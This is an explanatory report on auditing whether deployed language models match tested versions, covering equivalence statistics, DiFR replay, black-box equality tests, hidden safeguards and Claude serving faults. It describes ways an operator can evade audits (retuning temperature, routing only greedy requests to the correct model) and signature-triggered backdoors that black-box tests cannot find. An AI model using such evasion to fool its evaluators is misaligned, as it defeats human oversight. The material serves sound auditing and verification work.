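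A test of the deployed system is also a poor basis for claims about dangerous abilities, because someone may be able to bypass or remove its safeguards. An attacker can get around a filter, a thief who steals the weights can run the model without one, and the operator may relax safeguards for approved customers. Evaluators therefore need to test the least restricted version that anyone could plausibly obtain, with refusals removed as well. They need to test the product with its safeguards on to support claims about what ordinary users will experience.

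### Rules about which version to test

Anthropic's practice roughly follows this division. According to its card for the 5.1 models, evaluators used Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to match what general users get, and each section states which model they used. A product name doesn't fully identify a configuration, though. The card's introduction describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but in the audit of the full system, Mythos 5.1 ran with every safety classifier except those for hacking.

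Some rules instead specify when a changed model needs new tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes the company's policy on catastrophic risks as it stood in 2025. A model counted as notably more capable if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. For a model that met neither condition, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary". Claude Opus 4.1 met neither, but the company tested it voluntarily.

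This rule is a transfer argument whose fairly explicit third premise is that catastrophic risk depends only on how capable the model is. That premise is reasonable for dangerous abilities but much less so for refusals. A steering vector that weakens refusals needs no additional training and may leave capability scores unchanged, so it could make the model more likely to help an attacker without triggering a new test.

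The European Union's code of practice and the international guidance for evaluators, both discussed earlier, cover the model, the system around it, and the conditions in which it will run. Following either requires knowing which interventions are active, and outsiders often depend on the developer for that information.

### Disclosing interventions

Fable 5's hidden safeguard against helping develop frontier language models, described earlier, could have distorted outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which listed prompt modification, steering vectors and a small amount of fine-tuning as possible methods. A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at building training software could have received weakened answers and attributed the weakness to the model rather than the safeguard. The researcher could have learned from the card that such interventions existed, but not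 which answers they had affected.

According to the June 11 changelog in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic changed the safeguards and their description throughout the card. With a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead of hidden interventions, evaluators could identify the affected responses and exclude them or score them separately.

In a 2026 proposal, Camargo argues for this kind of openness more generally and distinguishes auditing a model from auditing the deployed system. Auditors can't tell from outputs which component caused a bias, so the proposal discusses disclosing the policies that operate at inference time and proving by technical means what a server is running. One such means is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An auditor can compare this with the fingerprint of the version they tested.

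A matching fingerprint shows that the software is the same, but not that every user gets the same treatment. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that steers political answers more strongly for users it classifies as receptive. An auditor with a new account might get weak steering or none, even though the server runs the software that the auditor approved. Camargo also describes "Probability Placement", in which an assistant favors a sponsor's product without labeling the answer as advertising. If that happened only for users who seemed ready to buy, a standard set of test questions could miss it. Disclosure would have to cover the intervention's existence, the conditions that turn it on, and the data that set its strength.

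Disclosure could help people get around safeguards, a concern Anthropic raised about Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A developer can partly address this by telling the public what kinds of intervention it uses and giving only evaluators the thresholds and a log of which responses each intervention affected. Evaluators could then interpret their results without showing attackers how to evade the safeguards, but the public would have to trust the evaluators' account.

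## How to test that behavior is unchanged

The most common error is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, and in a small sample even a large change may not produce surprising data. For example, if an intervention doubles the refusal rate from 5% to 10%, a test comparing 200 responses from the base model with 200 from the altered one will miss the change about half the time. Smaller samples miss it more often, so a developer who wants to report no difference has an incentive to test less.

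### Equivalence tests and their sample sizes

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer states a margin $M$ before collecting any data, and then assumes that the change is at least that large until the data rule it out. Let $\hat{D}$ be the observed difference between the two rates and $SE$ its standard error. At the 5% level, the developer can claim equivalence only if

$$|\hat{D}| + 1.645\,SE < M,$$

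which means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

With $n$ responses from each model and a rate of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. If there is no true change, $\hat{D}$ stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. To pass the test with 80% probability, the developer therefore needs

$$n = (1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{M^2}.$$

Showing that a 5% refusal rate moved by less than one percentage point takes about 8,100 responses per model. Showing that it moved by less than half a point takes four times as many. If the intervention actually raises the rate by half a point, showing that the change is below one point takes about 24,600 responses per model.

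Giving both models the same prompts can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the base model always refuses 4% of prompts, refuses another 2% half the time and never refuses the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 5%, but only the 2% it refuses half the time add random variation to the comparison. About 860 prompts are then enough if the intervention changes nothing.

Statistics can't supply the margin, which has to come from the safety claim.

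If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of committing a rare act on each trial, 3,000 trials will contain no cases about 5% of the time. Finding no cases in 3,000 trials therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Even if neither the base model nor the altered model commits the act in 3,000 trials, their rates may differ greatly. If the base model committed it once in a million responses and the altered model once in 2,000, the altered model's 3,000 trials would still have a 22% chance of containing no cases.

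### Checking the test before using it

Before comparing the two models, an evaluator should run the whole test with the base model compared against itself. A test at the 5% level should then raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. If it raises more, the test is picking up rounding, server load or some difference in setup.

The evaluator also needs to make a deliberate change to check that the test can detect differences of the size that matters. Karvonen and colleagues suggest slightly altering a trusted setup, for instance by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, to mark the largest difference the evaluator will tolerate. If the test can't distinguish the altered setup from the original, finding no difference with the real intervention is little evidence that behavior is unchanged.

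### Comparing probabilities on fixed text

An evaluator who can read both models' logits can compare their next-token probabilities directly instead of estimating them by counting responses. With teacher forcing, the evaluator can compute the total variation distance or KL divergence at every position of a fixed text. Half the text should come from the altered model, because text from the base model rarely includes anything that only the altered model would write.

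This comparison has little noise at most positions. Fu and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step over 50 runs. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by 5 points or more. Results were similar on four types of processor and for models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A five-point shift at one position is therefore weak evidence of a change, but a small shift in the same direction at thousands of positions is much stronger. The experiments used one processor at a time, so a service that splits a model across several needs its own measurement.

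Comparing activations is even more sensitive. In Activation-DiFR, one of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, the operator multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix to get a short list of numbers. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model does the same and measures the distance between the lists. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

Comparing logits or activations does not detect changes to the sampling step. A watermark applied to the sampling noise leaves both unchanged, as does a bug that discards the right token after the model has scored it.

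### DiFR, which replays the random draw

Token-DiFR, the other method, tests the model and the sampler together. The operator and the verifier share the random seed, so the verifier can regenerate the Gumbel noise. The verifier feeds the prompt and the operator's full response through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating text. At each position, let $t^*$ be the token the operator returned and $\hat{t}$ the token with the highest total of logit and noise in the trusted copy. The score is

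$$\delta = \bigl(z_{\hat{t}} + T G_{\hat{t}}\bigr) - \bigl(z_{t^*} + T G_{t^*}\bigr).$$

The score is zero when the tokens match. In the France example at temperature 1, suppose the noise brings "Paris" to 6.20, "a" to 6.17 and "Lyon" to 0.50. An operator who returned "a" would get a score of 0.03, which rounding could explain. Returning "Lyon" would give a score of 5.70, which is too large for rounding to explain. This test also uses teacher forcing, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later.

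The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from setups known to be correct. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with about a million tokens per setup. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which stored the model's running memory of the text in 8 bits.

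The choice of noise floor limited which changes the researchers could detect. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they pooled correct runs from different processors. They then could not use average scores to detect a temperature of 1.1, or a bug that chose at random between the two leading tokens 1% of the time. When the hardware matched, the method detected even the smallest of these changes within a few thousand tokens. One supposedly correct setup, which used different serving software, deviated about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so the researchers left it out of the main pool. If they had kept it, a real change of that size would have counted as noise.

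If the operator doesn't share a seed, the verifier can average how improbable the returned tokens are under the trusted model. For changes such as quantization, this takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples as testing with a shared seed. An operator can also easily evade this test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance. Greedy decoding needs no seed, but a dishonest operator could run the correct model only for greedy requests.

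A watermark in the sampling noise would fail Token-DiFR almost immediately, because it has the same effect as using the wrong seed. A verifier with the watermark key could recompute the watermarked noise and check the rest of the system.

### Model Equality Testing

Many outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies. Model Equality Testing, the method Gao and colleagues used in their audit of commercial services, compares a sample of responses from each system. It needs a measure of similarity between two responses to the same prompt, called a kernel. Their best kernel, $k$, counts the positions at which the two responses have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

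$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ come from the base model and $z$ and $z'$ from the altered one. If the two distributions are equal, responses from different models are as similar as responses from the same model, and the result is zero.

Suppose that, for a single token, the base model writes "overcast" 70% of the time and "grey" 30%, and a watermark key changes these to 91% and 9%. Two base draws match with probability 0.580, two watermarked draws with probability 0.836, and a base draw and a watermarked draw with probability 0.664. The statistic is 0.580 + 0.836 − 2 × 0.664 = 0.088. To judge whether an observed value could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the labels that show which model wrote each response, recomputes the statistic many times, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

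Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of ten responses per prompt, and up to 50 tokens per response. The median power, meaning the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The table shows how much this varied.

| Model | Red-green watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Base against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
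| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma with 8-bit weights, the test detected a difference no more often than when it compared the base model with itself. Passing the test in that case would therefore be no evidence that behavior was unchanged.

The audit covered nine companies in summer 2024 and cost less than a dollar per test. To be fair to the companies, the researchers flagged a service only if it differed from Meta's weights in both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's services failed every test. On one set of prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai passed every test although it disclosed that it used quantization, which may have been too slight for the test to detect. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

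A service can be flagged without being worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services.

### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API only once, because a company that sees the same prompt ten times might suspect an audit and send those requests to the correct model. They also generate 100 responses per prompt on a trusted copy of the model.

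The test ranks each token in a response by its likelihood among the trusted model's possible next tokens. In the France example, "Paris" ranks first and "a" second. The response's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The evaluator then finds the percentile of each service response's score among the scores of the 100 trusted responses. If the two systems have the same distribution, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A concentration at one end or in the middle indicates a change.

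Zhu and colleagues simulated services that sent between 0% and 100% of traffic to an altered model, and averaged their test's detection rate over that range. When the altered model used 4-bit weights, their test averaged 39% to 64% on three models, compared with 21% to 63% for Model Equality Testing. When hidden instructions removed the model's restraints, their test averaged 86% to 90%. Neither method could reliably detect 8-bit weights on Gemma or Mistral.

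In a test of live services, Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position, so the kernel found few matches. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell from 100% to 21%. Few users would call the missing space a change in the model's behavior.

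The Gumbel scheme, which watermarks the sampling noise, repeats responses to the same prompt when the key is fixed. A test that sends each prompt ten times would expose this repetition, but one that sends each prompt once would usually miss it. An evaluator therefore has to choose the design that fits the claim being tested.

### Changes that samples can't reveal

Every practical test on samples reduces long responses to a few features, and misses changes that don't affect those features. Gao and colleagues prove that their kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a base model answers a question about a drug with "Safe. Take it." half the time and "Unsafe. Avoid it." the other half. An altered model writes "Safe. Avoid it." and "Unsafe. Take it." equally often. Each word appears in each position as often as before, so the statistic is zero however many responses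 the evaluator collects. The rank-based test similarly can't detect a shift between responses with the same score.

Some kernels can detect any difference between two response distributions, given enough samples. One such kernel checks only whether two whole responses are identical. For long text, however, the number of samples needed can be too large to collect. Suppose a base model chooses uniformly among $2^{300}$ responses, and an altered model chooses uniformly among a random half of them. The total variation distance between the models is 0.5, which is large. But if an evaluator doesn't know which half the altered model uses, the only evidence of a difference is how often responses repeat, and repeats are unlikely before about $2^{150}$ samples. No test that uses only the samples can reliably distinguish the models with far fewer.

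Evaluators have to decide which changes in behavior would matter, then measure features of the output that would reveal them, such as refusals, working exploits or warnings about drug interactions.

Changes with a rare trigger are even harder to detect. Suppose an altered model matches the base model unless the prompt contains a secret phrase of ten words, each chosen at random from 50,000. There are about $10^{47}$ possible phrases, so no feasible set of test prompts would include the right one. Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors shows that the trigger can be a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the signing key can then find an input on which the two models differ, whatever queries the tester chooses.

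Only access to the system can close this gap. Someone who reads the serving code can see that it checks for a signature, even if they can't forge one. Developers who install an honest filter or a gated steering vector know what triggers it, so they can log each time it activates and test many inputs that set it off, rather than relying on random inputs to trigger it.

### A procedure for each criterion

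All of these procedures start with the base model against itself.

| Criterion | Procedure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Fix the prompt, seed, hardware and batch, then compare logits bit for bit | A mismatch that the base model's own reruns don't show |
| Same answer from the same draw | Replay the same noise on both models, prompt by prompt | More switched answers than the base model shows against itself |
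| Same distribution for one response | Compare next-token probabilities, or sample responses under many fresh keys | A distance above the noise floor |
| Same behavior across many responses | Repeat identical prompts under each of several keys | More agreement within a key than between keys |
| Near equality | Estimate the distance on users' prompts and on prompts an attacker would choose | An upper confidence limit above the margin |
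| Change only where flagged | Compare unflagged responses with the originals, and count false flags in each field | An altered unflagged response, or a field above its margin |
| Specificity | Measure related traits, chosen in advance, on plain and adversarial prompts | A confidence interval that extends beyond the margin |

For a watermark, the number of keys can matter more than the number of responses. Take a request that the base model refuses half the time, and send it 100 times under each of 20 keys. If the draws are independent, the refusal rate should be between about 40% and 60% under nearly every key. If all responses under a key share a draw, each key gives either 0% or 100%. In between, let $\rho$ be the correlation between responses under the same key and $m$ the number of responses per key. The total then carries as much information about the average rate as

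$$\frac{\text{number of responses}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 2,000 responses are worth only about 180. An equivalence test that counted them as 2,000 would give false confidence. An operator who will deploy just one key should also test that key by itself.

Paired prompts show effects on individual answers. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, 41 outcomes switch from answer to refusal and 39 switch from refusal to answer. The refusal rate rises by only 0.2 points, but 80 outcomes changed. If 12 outcomes switch when the base model is rerun with the same noise, about 68 of the 80 switches are due to the intervention.

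A filter needs a separate test in each field where false flags would matter. A random sample of 3,000 requests, of which 1% concern chemistry, would contain only about 30 chemistry questions. If the filter flagged none of them by mistake, its false-positive rate on chemistry questions could still be nearly 10%. The developer could instead collect 3,000 harmless chemistry requests and run the filter on the base model's answers without blocking anything.

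Testing many fields also raises the sample size needed for each. If a test has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence in one field, it has only an 11% chance of confirming it in all of ten independent fields, even when nothing has changed. For a 5% refusal rate and a one-percentage-point margin, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence in all ten requires about 14,700 responses per model in each field.

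A developer testing a steered model should fix which related traits to test, and the margin for each, before seeing any results, and should keep the prompts used to choose the steering strength out of the final test. The developer should also write new adversarial prompts against the steered model. Small benchmarks can rule out only large changes. For example, if the base model scores 55% on Goyal and Daumé's 500 MMLU questions and the two models' errors are independent, the developer would have a good chance of confirming only that the score moved by less than about 9 points.

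### Three faults in Claude's serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and says it has "strict equivalence standards for model implementations", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults broke that equivalence without changing the weights. The table combines InfoQ's account with Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025) and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial retelling of McAllister's postmortem for the company. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

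| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent requests to servers set up for a longer context window | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Made tokens likely that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in English replies | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug in the step that selects the most likely tokens | Sometimes dropped the most likely token of all | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Almost two weeks for Haiku 3.5 |

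(Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai characters to the dropped tokens, but the postmortem treats these as separate faults.)

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected the same people repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

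In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

The routing error would have been hard to find from average scores alone because it affected so few requests. Suppose misrouting cut a request's chance of success from 70% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and a standard significance test would need about 1.3 million responses from before the fault began and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 16% affected, it would need about 3,200 from each period. An evaluation that bypassed the production routing would have missed the error at any sample size.

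The compiler bug called for a different test. Its effects depended on batch size, on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A replay such as Token-DiFR would give a high divergence score whenever the software dropped a token that should have been chosen by a clear margin, as long as the verifier checked responses from the affected servers.

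Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production systems. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. The objection is strong for this bug because the faulty step was a fast approximation to an exact calculation. Engineers could have compared the two directly on many inputs and batch sizes, without judging any responses. Unit tests would have done little about the routing error, because the software involved worked correctly but on the wrong servers.

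### The Claude Code changes of 2026

A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so an evaluator testing the models through it would have missed the problems.

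The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

The deletion bug had a rare trigger, a user returning to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once at that point, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. A test that runs each task from start to finish without a break would never trigger the bug. It got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for engineers to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now plans to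 have more of its staff use the exact public version.
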